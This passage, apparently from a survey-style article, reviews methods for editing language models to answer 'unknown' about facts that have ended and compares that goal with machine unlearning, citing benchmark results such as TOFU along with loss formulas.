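AlphaEdit removed nearly all the old answers but moderately damaged the model's recall of other facts. WISE did less damage but removed fewer old answers, and many came back when GPT-4 rephrased the questions, possibly because the routing did not recognise the new wording and used the original layer. ROME and MEMIT severely damaged the model, and the damage grew with the number of edits. ROME's score on retained facts was 0.27 after 20 withdrawals and 0.04 after 40.

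The two best methods were less dependable in other tests. On Mistral 7B, WISE reduced the overlap for retained facts to 0.13. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit left an overlap of 0.52 for withdrawn facts. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on a set of invented contracts and then withdrew 20 facts about them. AlphaEdit again removed the old answers, but overlap for the other contract facts fell from 1.0 to 0.25. WISE kept overlap for the other facts at 0.94 but left it at 0.68 for the withdrawn ones.

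An overlap near zero shows that the old answer has gone, but not that the model abstained, because "I don't know", a wrong name and nonsense all score zero. Li and colleagues give an example in which AlphaEdit removed the answer and the model produced odd tokens such as "times". After an edit to Inter Miami's captaincy, a model that invented a successor would score as well as one that said "unknown". The retained questions came from the rest of the collection and were not written to ask other things about the edited subjects, so they cannot show whether each edit affected one relation or everything about its subject.

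### Better wording and fewer edits

The first edits used stock phrases chosen at random. Li and colleagues then had the model write a refusal for each question, giving it examples such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." They tested these refusals on 20 withdrawn facts. On rephrased questions, overlap (lower is better) fell from 0.21 to 0.10 with AlphaEdit and from 0.56 to 0.48 with WISE. On the original questions, however, overlap with WISE rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

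Twenty people also rated the replies from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness (not misleading or making things up) and on how well the refusal fitted the question. Tailored refusals fitted the questions better with both methods. Trustworthiness rose for AlphaEdit and fell for WISE, though WISE still had the highest rating. These ratings are better evidence of abstention than the overlap scores, but the raters scored only replies that they judged to have lost the old answer, and average ratings do not show how often a model said that it didn't know.

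Tailored text could be especially useful for an ended fact, because it can include what the editor knows. The target for Inter Miami might be "Messi has left the club, and I don't know who the captain is now." This target also names the relation, captain, which might help keep the edit from changing answers about the stadium. Li and colleagues did not test such targets.

A shared target also lets an editor join several questions into a single prompt and edit the model to give one refusal to all of them, which would be impossible if each question needed its own answer. Li and colleagues tried this with 80 withdrawn facts, and the table shows how the overlap changed with the number of questions in each edit.

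| Questions per edit | ROME: withdrawn | ROME: retained | MEMIT: withdrawn | MEMIT: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

With five questions per edit, ROME and MEMIT needed 16 edits instead of 80 and came close to AlphaEdit's scores of 0.11 and 0.75. Larger groups did less damage but left more of the old answers in place. The edits also worked on single, rephrased questions, where overlap was 0.03 for ROME and 0.04 for MEMIT with groups of five. The model may have learned to abstain on each fact, or it may have lost its knowledge of the subjects altogether. Asking about other properties of the same subjects would distinguish between these explanations.

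### A learned token for "I don't know"

Removing an old answer is easier than controlling what takes its place. Jung and colleagues' LightEdit stores new facts outside the weights and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token when the model replies. This works well when the prompt contains a replacement. When a fact is withdrawn without one, lowering the probability of an old answer such as "Messi" could lead the model to name the next most likely player.

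Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniErase*, observe that an ordinary edit needs a new object and that no existing token stands for having forgotten something. They therefore add a token to the model's vocabulary and train it to trigger an admission of ignorance. If u is the new token, q a question about a fact to withdraw and a a reply such as "I don't know", the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\,(a \oplus u \mid q \oplus u)\right]$$

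where ⊕ joins pieces of text. Only the vectors that represent the new token change, and the rest of the model stays fixed. The u on the left teaches the model to produce the token as well as respond to it. With so few training questions, the model might learn to produce it after everything, so Yu and colleagues use one vector for both reading and writing the token, which reduced the problem. They then train the token further, with chat formatting around the question and with small disturbances to the weights, so that it still works after the edit.

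At this stage the model still answers the question normally unless somebody adds the token. The second stage uses a locate-and-edit method to make the token the first thing the model produces:

$$q \;\rightarrow\; u \;\rightarrow\; \text{“I don't know”}$$

Each edit now has to make only one token likely, because the model has already learned what follows it. The key also comes from the model's internal state for the whole question, whereas ROME's comes from the subject placed after random text. In principle, the key can therefore represent the relation as well as the subject, so an edit could change the answer about the captain without affecting the one about the stadium.

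On TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, UniErase forgot more than the method that had previously been best at forgetting, and preserved about four times as much general ability. That ratio makes UniErase sound better than it is, because the earlier method had lost about 80% of the model's general ability. If both figures use the same measure, UniErase kept roughly 79%. It also forgot about 36% more effectively than the method that had been best at preserving ability. Neither comparison counts abstentions separately, though a developer could easily count them by checking whether each reply begins with the token.

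### Does an edit change more than the wording?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that locate-and-edit methods often create a shortcut from a subject to a phrase without changing what the model treats as true. In one example, an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model then completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

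They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods and tested both positive and negative edits with both positive and negative tests. The table shows the percentage of completions that matched the edit's target word for Llama 3 8B, with two of the methods on two of the four datasets. A good edit would score close to zero in the second and fourth rows.

| Edit and test | Multi-Counterfact: AlphaEdit | Multi-Counterfact: MEMIT | Wiki-Counterfact: AlphaEdit | Wiki-Counterfact: MEMIT |
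|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit "is English", test "is" | 95.6 | 98.2 | 65.4 | 77.5 |
| Edit "is English", test "is not" | 73.1 | 69.4 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Edit "is not English", test "is not" | 96.0 | 97.8 | 64.2 | 73.7 |
| Edit "is not English", test "is" | 83.0 | 81.5 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

The bottom row matters most for ended facts. An editor who learns that Messi has left might enter "The captain of Inter Miami is not Messi". More than 80% of the time on Multi-Counterfact, edits of this form led the model to assert what the edit denied. ROME's procedure may explain this. The search for v\* rewards the target word, the new value attaches to the subject's name, and the "not" between them has little influence. With these methods, a negated sentence is likely to strengthen the outdated answer.

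The second row is weaker evidence because the model may have given some of those completions without the edit. "Not English" was already a true and natural way to finish a sentence about a French speaker. The results also vary more between datasets than Liu and colleagues suggest when they say all nine methods collapse on all four. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 8B gave the target after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases, though the ordinary edits also succeeded less often there.

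A true-or-false test gave similar results. Liu and colleagues joined each prompt to its new answer and asked the edited model to judge the statement, so the right reply was always "true". On Multi-Counterfact, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for 86.0% of AlphaEdit's edits but judged only 31.2% of the statements true. For MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the edited models mostly rejected statements containing the new answers.

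None of these edits had "I don't know" as the target. If an edit to "unknown" works through the same kind of shortcut, the model could say "I don't know" when asked who captains Inter Miami and still agree that Messi does. If the shortcut covered more questions, the model would also say "I don't know" when asked whether Messi is captain, although the right answer is now "no".

Fine-tuning can leave a similar contradiction. In *The Future of Facts*, researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and then trained them further on sentences that all replaced the original answer with a new one. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked whether a particular cure was right. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which repeated the new answer many times but never denied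 the old one. They point out that real news reports of a new fact also seldom say that the old one no longer holds.

Commercial models show some signs of this too. The same researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain position in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than another song from the top ten. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most requests to supply little-known facts, but did not abstain in the same way when asked to verify them. Teaching a model to answer "unknown" to "Who is the captain?" may therefore have no effect on its answer to "Is Messi the captain?".

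The obvious way to handle a fact that has ended is to train the model on both kinds of question, with "unknown" as the answer to one and "no" as the answer to the other. A model can learn from such examples more easily through full fine-tuning than through a method that stores a single value under the subject's name. The invented facts would be good for testing this, because the researchers control every sentence in which a fact appears.

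### Memories that can be removed

An editor might avoid these problems by keeping each fact in its own removable set of weights. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and a more ambitious one, making learned facts depend on the date. They trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, on top of a fixed three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The adapters learned dated facts about invented people, and the model received the current time as a set of numbers. For example, if a user preferred Boston and later switched to Seattle, the right answer depends on whether the time given to the model is before or after the switch.

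Siavoshian and colleagues found that adapters trained with dates did not learn a general rule for when each fact applied. They tested 62 pairs of questions, one from before a change and one from after it, with each fact seven days old. Ages of five to nine days had been left out of the training. The adapters answered no pair correctly, while the same base model answered 59 pairs correctly when the prompt contained the full dated history and all 62 when it contained four retrieved records. The adapters had learned the facts, and for times included in the training they usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. On this evidence, dated text in a memory is clearly the better choice for an ended fact.

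Removal worked much better in a separate system that gives each fact its own unit of weights and a key based on its question. When the model receives a question, the units whose keys match it best contribute most to the answer. Deleting a unit removes its contribution without changing the other units' weights. Siavoshian and colleagues tested this on facts from TOFU. Recall of the facts to be deleted rose from 0.01 to 0.98 when the model learned them, then fell back to 0.01 after they deleted the units. Recall of the retained facts stayed at 0.97.

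Siavoshian and colleagues did not measure whether the model abstained after a deletion. A recall of 0.01 shows only that the model almost never gave the stored answer. A small test on the shared adapter, which stores all the facts together, suggests that abstention needs separate training. The adapter invented answers for seven of eight attributes that nobody had supplied. After they made abstentions 20% of the training examples, it invented none, and its recall of learned facts rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.96. The unmodified base model invented no answers in four cases, so a model that returned to its original behaviour after a deletion might abstain, but four cases are too few to rely on.

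Deletion would not help with Messi's captaincy, because the old answer is in the base model's own weights and has no removable unit. If an editor had added a unit naming Messi's successor, B, and B then left too, deleting that unit might make the model name Messi again. The editor would instead need to keep the unit and replace its content with "unknown".

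## How does the goal differ from that of machine unlearning?

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned a fact. An edit to "unknown" is meant to add the information that the fact is no longer true. Both should stop the model from giving the old answer, and some researchers treat them as a single task. But they require different replies to most other questions about the fact, so a method can do well by one standard and fail the other.

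### A model that never saw the data

Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy concerns. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and doesn't want language models to answer questions about them. A developer could delete the article from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this would cost far too much for a large model. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

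The retrained model therefore sets the standard. Let D be the training data and D<sub>F</sub> the forget set, and let f<sub>retain</sub> be a model trained only on the rest, D<sub>R</sub> = D ∖ D<sub>F</sub>. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, count unlearning as successful if

$$f_{\text{unlearn}}(x) \approx f_{\text{retain}}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

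This condition does not require answers to be true or useful. If the retrained model would get a question wrong, the unlearned model should get it wrong in much the same way.

An edit to "unknown" should make the model reflect more data than it had before. The editor has an announcement, n, that typically appeared after the model's training ended, so the edited model should reflect D ∪ {n}. Retraining on D ∪ {n} would be a poor standard for the edit, because models learn facts mainly through repetition, and one announcement among years of articles about Messi's captaincy might have little effect. A tester has to work out the right answers from what the announcement implies, as in the toy case of players A, B and C.

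### How TOFU tests for forgetting

Maini and colleagues made the comparison with a retrained model practical by using facts that a model learns in fine-tuning. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. After fine-tuning a model on all 4,000 pairs, they tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also fine-tuned a second model on only the pairs about the remaining authors. Since the authors are fictional, neither model could have learned about them before fine-tuning.

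The test compares how strongly the two models prefer right answers to wrong ones. For each question q in the forget set, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The numerator is the average probability that the model gives to the five wrong answers in 𝒜, and the denominator is the probability it gives to the right answer, ã. The exponents correct for answer length. The right answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording the model was trained on.

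One question is about the genre that the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. If a model gives the right answer a length-corrected probability of 0.8 and the wrong answers an average of 0.2, its truth ratio is 0.25, which suggests that it has learned the answer. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might give 0.5 and 0.45, for a ratio of 0.9.

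Maini and colleagues then compare the two models' ratios over the whole forget set with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If F<sub>u</sub>(t) is the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most t, and F<sub>r</sub>(t) is the same share for the retain-only model, the test finds the largest gap between them:

$$D_{KS} = \sup_t \left| F_u(t) - F_r(t) \right|$$

The p-value of this test, called the model's "forget quality", is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this test. When Maini and colleagues compared the retain-only version of Llama-2-7B with the version that had learned everything, the p-value was about 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup>.

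Researchers usually treat 0.05 as the pass mark. This is a lenient use of a significance test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and differences are harder to find with small forget sets. By the standard approximation, a gap of about 0.10 is enough to fail a model on 20 authors (400 questions), but on two authors (40 questions) the gap must be about 0.30.

Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the two-author task. On the larger tasks, some models scored well on forgetting but became unusable for anything else. Methods have since improved. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average scores above that threshold for small Llama models, with little loss of general ability compared with the retain-only model.

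### The case that the two tasks are one

Peng and colleagues describe the edit to "unknown" as a form of unlearning because both are meant to remove an old answer. Li and colleagues, who used editing methods to replace facts with admissions of ignorance, argue more fully that unlearning is a form of editing. They reason that an unlearned model should behave like one that has never seen the data, and developers typically train chat models to admit ignorance about things they haven't seen. The right target for unlearning is therefore a sentence such as "I don't know", which makes unlearning an edit with an "empty" new answer.

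Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, express the same idea as an optimisation problem. Whether a developer edits or unlearns, the new parameters θ′ should minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta'; Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}(\theta'; Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta', \theta)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers to Q<sup>+</sup>, the questions whose answers should change. The second penalises changed answers to Q<sup>−</sup>, the questions whose answers should stay the same, and the third penalises large changes to the model. Editing and unlearning differ only in the distribution of answers that the first term rewards. That distribution favours a new fact in editing but is neutral in unlearning, as if the model had to complete "Paris is the capital of" with a blank.

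This explains why the same software can often do both jobs. But almost any targeted change to a model fits the formula, so the fit is weak evidence that the goals are the same. A neutral distribution also differs from an abstention, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over Inter Miami's squad will still name a player when asked. Luo and colleagues never tested the neutral target, because their experiments used the unlearning method to teach a rewritten fact.

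Li and colleagues' argument depends on an empirical assumption, that a model which had never seen a fact would say so.

### Would a retrained model abstain?

The retain-only model in TOFU apparently guesses when asked about authors it was not trained on. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that its answers about them are often correct, including some that would be hard to infer. The paper suggests that the forgotten authors are similar enough to the retained ones for a model to infer some of their details. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions that all have answers probably also teaches the model to always answer.

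Cho and colleagues found something similar in image generators. They trained models without any pictures in the style of Van Gogh and then asked for that style. Across training runs, the models consistently drew in one recognisable but wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, rather than a neutral one. Two unlearning methods that scored 98% and 100% on the usual test produced pictures with no consistent style, so they had removed Van Gogh's style without reproducing the behaviour of a model that had never seen it.

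A retrained chat model is more likely to abstain when the subject is obscure. Ferrando and colleagues' work on Gemma suggests that unfamiliar names make a model decline to answer, so a model trained without any text about a private individual might well abstain when asked about them. Maini and colleagues expect most removal requests to come from private individuals, and they doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president or a pop star. But many facts that stop being true concern famous people and organisations. If a developer removed every document naming Inter Miami's captain, the remaining training data would still describe Messi as the club's most famous player. The retrained model might guess that he was captain, and an unlearned model that made the same guess would be behaving correctly by the standard of unlearning.

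### When a wrong answer scores best

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show how far apart the two standards can be. They used three editing methods on Llama-2-7B to make it forget 20 of TOFU's authors, with one edit for each of the 400 questions. They tried three kinds of new answer:

- The word "dummy", which earlier research had found to work better with ROME than "I don't know".
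- A wrong answer in the same form as the right one, such as an invented book title.
- An "avoidant" answer, in which the model says it has no information about the author and then mentions something else, such as *Pride and Prejudice*.

The methods were ROME, WISE and IKE. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the edit in the prompt with some worked examples. The table shows the most informative results, along with those for one of Maini and colleagues' original methods, which fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know". Utility measures performance on everything outside the forget set.

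| Method and new answer | Truth ratio | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 0.674 | 1 | 0.614 |
| IKE, wrong answer | 0.712 | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.697 | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE, avoidant answer | 0.539 | 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 0.452 |
| IKE, "dummy" | 0.508 | 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 0.338 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 0.547 | 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 0.538 |

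Only two combinations passed the 0.05 threshold. IKE passed by teaching the model false statements about the authors, and ROME passed but badly damaged the model, which answered a question about Montenegro's genre by repeating the word "dummy". The two attempts to make the model answer that it did not know, through IKE's avoidant answers and through fine-tuning, fell far short of the threshold.

The avoidant answers did well on the usual measures of editing. IKE scored 99.9% on the edited questions, 99.7% on rephrased versions, and 91.9% on questions whose answers should have stayed the same. The low forget quality means only that the model still preferred the authors' real details to false ones more strongly than the retain-only model did. For somebody who needs to know that a fact has lapsed, a wrong answer is the worst of the three outcomes. It is like naming some other player as Inter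 Miami's captain, and it gives the reader no reason to check.

Fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know" shows why unlearning researchers distrust abstention. The model's replies contained almost none of the words in the right answers, but the probability it assigned to those answers, corrected for length, still averaged 0.848, compared with 0.148 for the retain-only model. The model had learned not to output information that it still contained. This is a serious failure if the information is somebody's address, but reasonable if it is the name of a former captain.

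The success of wrong answers is partly an artefact of the test. Hossain and Kagal took their wrong answers from the same set that TOFU uses to calculate the truth ratio, so teaching the model one of them directly raises the ratio's numerator. IKE doesn't change the weights, so anybody who ran the model without the added prompt would get the old answers. Hossain and Kagal point out that this makes IKE unsuitable where users can access the model itself. WISE's results are harder to interpret because the implementation didn't apply its edits when the model wrote free text. All these results come from one fairly old model and invented authors about whom nothing had changed, so they show a conflict between two measures more than how good the methods are.

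Forget quality can be misleading even as a measure of unlearning. Cho and colleagues tried to remove two authors from a Llama 3.1 model using gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the right answers less likely. The logarithm of the model's forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like substantial progress, though it is still far below the threshold of about −1.3 on this scale. Yet in the examples they give, the model still reproduced word for word the answers it was supposed to have forgotten.

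Cho and colleagues propose comparing the two models' full range of replies instead. Their measure, FADE, draws 100 answers to each question from each model and checks how likely the other model was to produce them. This is closer to what unlearning requires, but it would be an even worse guide for withdrawn facts, because a model that reliably answers "I don't know" will score badly if the retrained model guesses.

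### Forgetting that a drug was withdrawn

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, use the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. They call it essential to unlearn such knowledge, then show the results of two unlearning methods. After one, the model invented a description of the drug, and after the other, it produced repeated, meaningless tokens.

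Gu and colleagues object to both results because the model should have said that it no longer had information about Vioxx. They argue that a made-up substitute misleads people more than an open statement of uncertainty. That is true, but saying "I don't know" would still be a bad answer. Suppose somebody finds an old packet of Vioxx and asks whether to take it for a sore knee. The model should warn them that the drug was withdrawn and explain why, which it can't do if its information about the drug has been erased.

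After an edit, the model would still identify Vioxx as a painkiller, but as one that doctors used to prescribe and that is no longer on sale. "Unknown" would be the right answer only to a question that the withdrawal leaves open, such as which drug a particular patient's doctor prescribed instead.

Unlearning with a narrower forget set, made up only of documents that recommend Vioxx, could work only if the training data already included reports of the drug's withdrawal. When a fact changes after training, the data contains no such reports. If the reports were included, a model retrained without the recommendations might give the right warning. But the reports also describe what the drug was for, so the model would hardly have unlearned that use.

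The table below compares the two goals for Messi's invented transfer. The unlearning column assumes that the forget set contains every document that says who has captained Inter Miami.

| | Edit to "unknown" | Machine unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | The fact has ended | Somebody wants the data removed |
| Who captains Inter Miami? | Unknown | Whatever the retrained model would say, possibly "Messi" |
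| Is Messi the captain? | No | Whatever the retrained model would say |
| Was Messi captain before? | Yes | No better than a guess |
| Why is he no longer captain? | He left the club | No knowledge that anything changed |
| Which club does Messi play for? | Inter Milan | Inter Miami |
| Is it a failure if the old answer can be recovered? | Only if the model gives it as current | Yes |

The difference is clearest in the question about Messi's club. Unlearning his captaincy adds no information about his transfer, so a model that has unlearned it perfectly should still answer that he plays in Miami.

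TOFU also tests a broader kind of forgetting than an edit needs. The model has to forget everything about an author, which Maini and colleagues call entity-level forgetting. They left removing a single answer about a person for later work. Editing the captaincy is this narrower task, since the model should keep what it knows about Inter Miami's stadium and Messi's birthplace. A good score on TOFU therefore wouldn't show that a method can withdraw one fact and leave related facts intact.

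### Does it matter if the old answer survives?

Old facts often survive an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT edits that replaced one answer with another. They found that very different edits depend on the same fairly small part of the changed weights. When they switched that part off, the model again preferred the old answer for 68% to 82% of the edits they hadn't used to find it, depending on the model and method.

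Their explanation is that the edit adds an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that the original fact, though still in the model, no longer reaches the output. This would also help explain why edits seldom carry over to related facts, since questions that take another route through the model may miss the new signal. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, likewise found that old answers are often recoverable after both editing and unlearning.

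Leaving the old fact recoverable is a failure for privacy. A person who asks a company to remove their address wants nobody to be able to get it from the model, even someone with a copy of the weights and plenty of time. Baser and colleagues include a stricter condition in their definition of unlearning, which is that an outsider should not be able to tell a forgotten fact from one the model never learned. A model that answers "I used to have this person's address" fails that condition because it reveals that the address was once there.

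An edit to "unknown" should usually fail this condition. The most helpful reply about Inter Miami's captain is that Messi has left and the successor is unknown, because the user then learns which fact changed and what it used to be. Nobody is harmed if an expert can extract a former captain's name, which is also in old newspapers. The model also needs the name to answer questions about the past.

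It still matters that the old answer survives in the weights if it comes back in ordinary use. The model might name Messi when a user rephrases the question, or address a letter to him when asked to write to the captain. But the developer can check for this by testing many natural questions, and doesn't have to defend the model against a determined attacker. The model also may not be able to use the old fact properly even if it survives in the weights. The models that Yin and colleagues edited with ROME and MEMIT rarely named former office-holders, even though Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that much of that knowledge was probably still present. A good edit would let the model use the old answer for questions about the past but not for questions about the present. Neither group tested an edit whose new answer was "unknown".

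### Where the goals coincide

The goals overlap most when all that matters is that the model stops giving the old answer. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, studied one such case, in which code-writing models use outdated library functions. In one example, a model had to check whether an object was close enough to its goal. In five attempts, it used the outdated function `torch.norm` once, its official replacement once, and other plausible approaches three times.

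An ordinary edit would push the model towards the official replacement and might make it less likely to use other solutions. Liu and colleagues therefore require only that the model stop using the old function. They tested eight unlearning methods on three small models, using more than 7,000 cases in which the model had produced outdated code. The best compromise was gradient difference, which trains the model against examples it should forget and in favour of examples it should keep.

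They also found that functions were considerably harder to forget if the library had retired them after the model's training data ended. This is probably because the data contained plenty of code that used the old function and little or none that avoided it. Ended facts often stopped being true after that point as well, so they may also be harder to forget.

"Anything but the old function" is a sensible target for code, because a programmer can often choose among several functions that work. But a club usually has one captain, so a model that names anybody but Messi is probably wrong.

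The two goals also overlap when the information to be removed is false, and some unlearning researchers have changed their tests for this case. *CURaTE* (2026) covers several reasons for removing data, and when the aim is to stop a model from spreading false claims, it measures how closely the reply resembles a refusal such as "I don't know" instead of how far it is from the old answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, goes further and makes "honest ignorance" part of the goal. A method built to that standard would be a much better starting point for edits to "unknown" than one built to match a retrained model.

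Unlearning suits retracted claims better than facts that have ended. After a newspaper retracts its report that A is captain, "unknown" is the right answer about both the present and the past, and an honest model that was never trained on the report would give the same answer. But if a user cites the report as proof, the model should answer that the newspaper has retracted it, and a model that has unlearned the report can't give that answer.

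Sometimes a fact calls for both editing and unlearning. If a private individual moves house, her old address is out of date, and she may also want it removed from the model. An edit that made the model say "she used to live at this address, and her new one is unknown" would be accurate but would still violate her privacy. The developer should then use the stricter standard of unlearning and accept that the model will lose a true fact about the past.

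## Do unlearned models admit that they do not know?

Unlearned models mostly don't admit that they don't know. Some invent answers, others produce nonsense, and models trained to refuse often change their reply when asked again.

An unlearned model that matched one retrained without the forgotten data would still often invent answers instead of admitting that it does not know. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o check the answers that TOFU's retain-only model gave about the forgotten authors. GPT-4o judged 74% of the answers to be invented.

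### What each method trains a model to do

Most unlearning methods that retrain a model's weights minimise a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on examples to keep, or a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The forget loss determines what happens to the unwanted answer, and it comes in three main kinds.

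Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. For a question x with the unwanted answer y, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This loss has no lowest value, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gentler. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, p<sub>0</sub>:

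$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, and the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. If β is 1, the push is about 18% of its starting strength when the answer is a tenth as likely as before. Gu and colleagues, who used the Vioxx example, describe NPO as unbounded too, but the formula they give is bounded. Both losses depend only on the probability of the old answer. A model can lower that probability by making another name, an admission of ignorance or a string of repeated tokens more likely, and neither loss favours any of these.

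RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_\theta(t;x) - c\,u \right\|^2\right]$$

Here M<sub>θ</sub>(t;x) is the model's activation for token t at one layer, L(x) is the number of tokens, u is a random direction and c sets the size of the target. Later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the text is about. Yuan and colleagues' ME+GD does something similar at the output by training the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Neither method trains the model to give a particular reply.

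The third kind of loss does specify one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\right]$$

where y<sub>idk</sub> is a random choice from 100 replies such as "I don't know". On TOFU, Yuan and colleagues found that this training spread to the retained authors, because questions about them look like questions about the forgotten ones. The probability of the correct retained answers hardly changed, but the refusals had become more likely still. An ordinary retain loss mainly protects that probability, so it did little to stop the spread.

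Yuan and colleagues therefore added an "answer preservation" loss on retained questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct answer is much more likely than the refusal, and it has a stronger effect on training as the gap between them narrows. One experiment trained Llama 3 8B to forget 20 real people and tested it on 20 others, using a score that drops to zero if any of its components does. The original model scored 0.61. Ordinary "I don't know" training reduced this to 0.00, while the combined method, IDK+AP, kept it at 0.53. However, accuracy on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, still fell from 51.1% to 33.6% with IDK+AP.

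The replies show the differences more clearly than the losses do. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on contracts between invented companies, tried to make it forget one contract, and asked it for that contract's effective date.

| Method | Reply |
|---|---|
| None (the correct answer) | 06-02-1998 |
| Retraining without the contract | 05-09-2002 |
| Gradient ascent | 06-03-2007 |
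| NPO | 05-09-2019 |
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals to the old answers | "I'm not sure what you're asking." |
| LUNAR | "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract…" |

A user could not tell the three wrong dates from the right one. DPO's reply doesn't mislead, but it suggests the question was unclear. Only LUNAR's reply would suit a fact that is no longer true.

### How often do they refuse?

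Gu and colleagues compared nine methods by a standard they call honesty, which requires a model to recognize its limits and state them consistently. On retained topics, the model should keep its knowledge and express it faithfully. On forgotten topics, it fails if it reproduces the removed knowledge, makes up a substitute, or refuses once and then abandons the refusal under mild questioning. The plausible false answers that scored best on TOFU's forget quality therefore fail this standard.

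They asked the unlearned models about 1,200 questions on hazardous knowledge, with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure. When a model refused, they asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The table shows the percentage of all questions that Zephyr 7B refused at first and the percentage it refused both times. BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to protect retained knowledge better.

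| Method | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| ME+GD | 3.58 | 3.10 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 |

RMU removed hazardous knowledge well, but the model did not refuse any more often than before. Its 1.36% refusal rate may not reflect real refusals, because Gu and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases, and a check against GPT-4.1-mini showed that this method wrongly flagged 2.3% of ordinary replies.

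Gradient ascent and NPO did worse because they ruined the model. After NPO, Zephyr answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591, and no longer followed instructions. These models often picked "I don't know" in multiple-choice tests, but a control showed that the option's meaning was not the reason.

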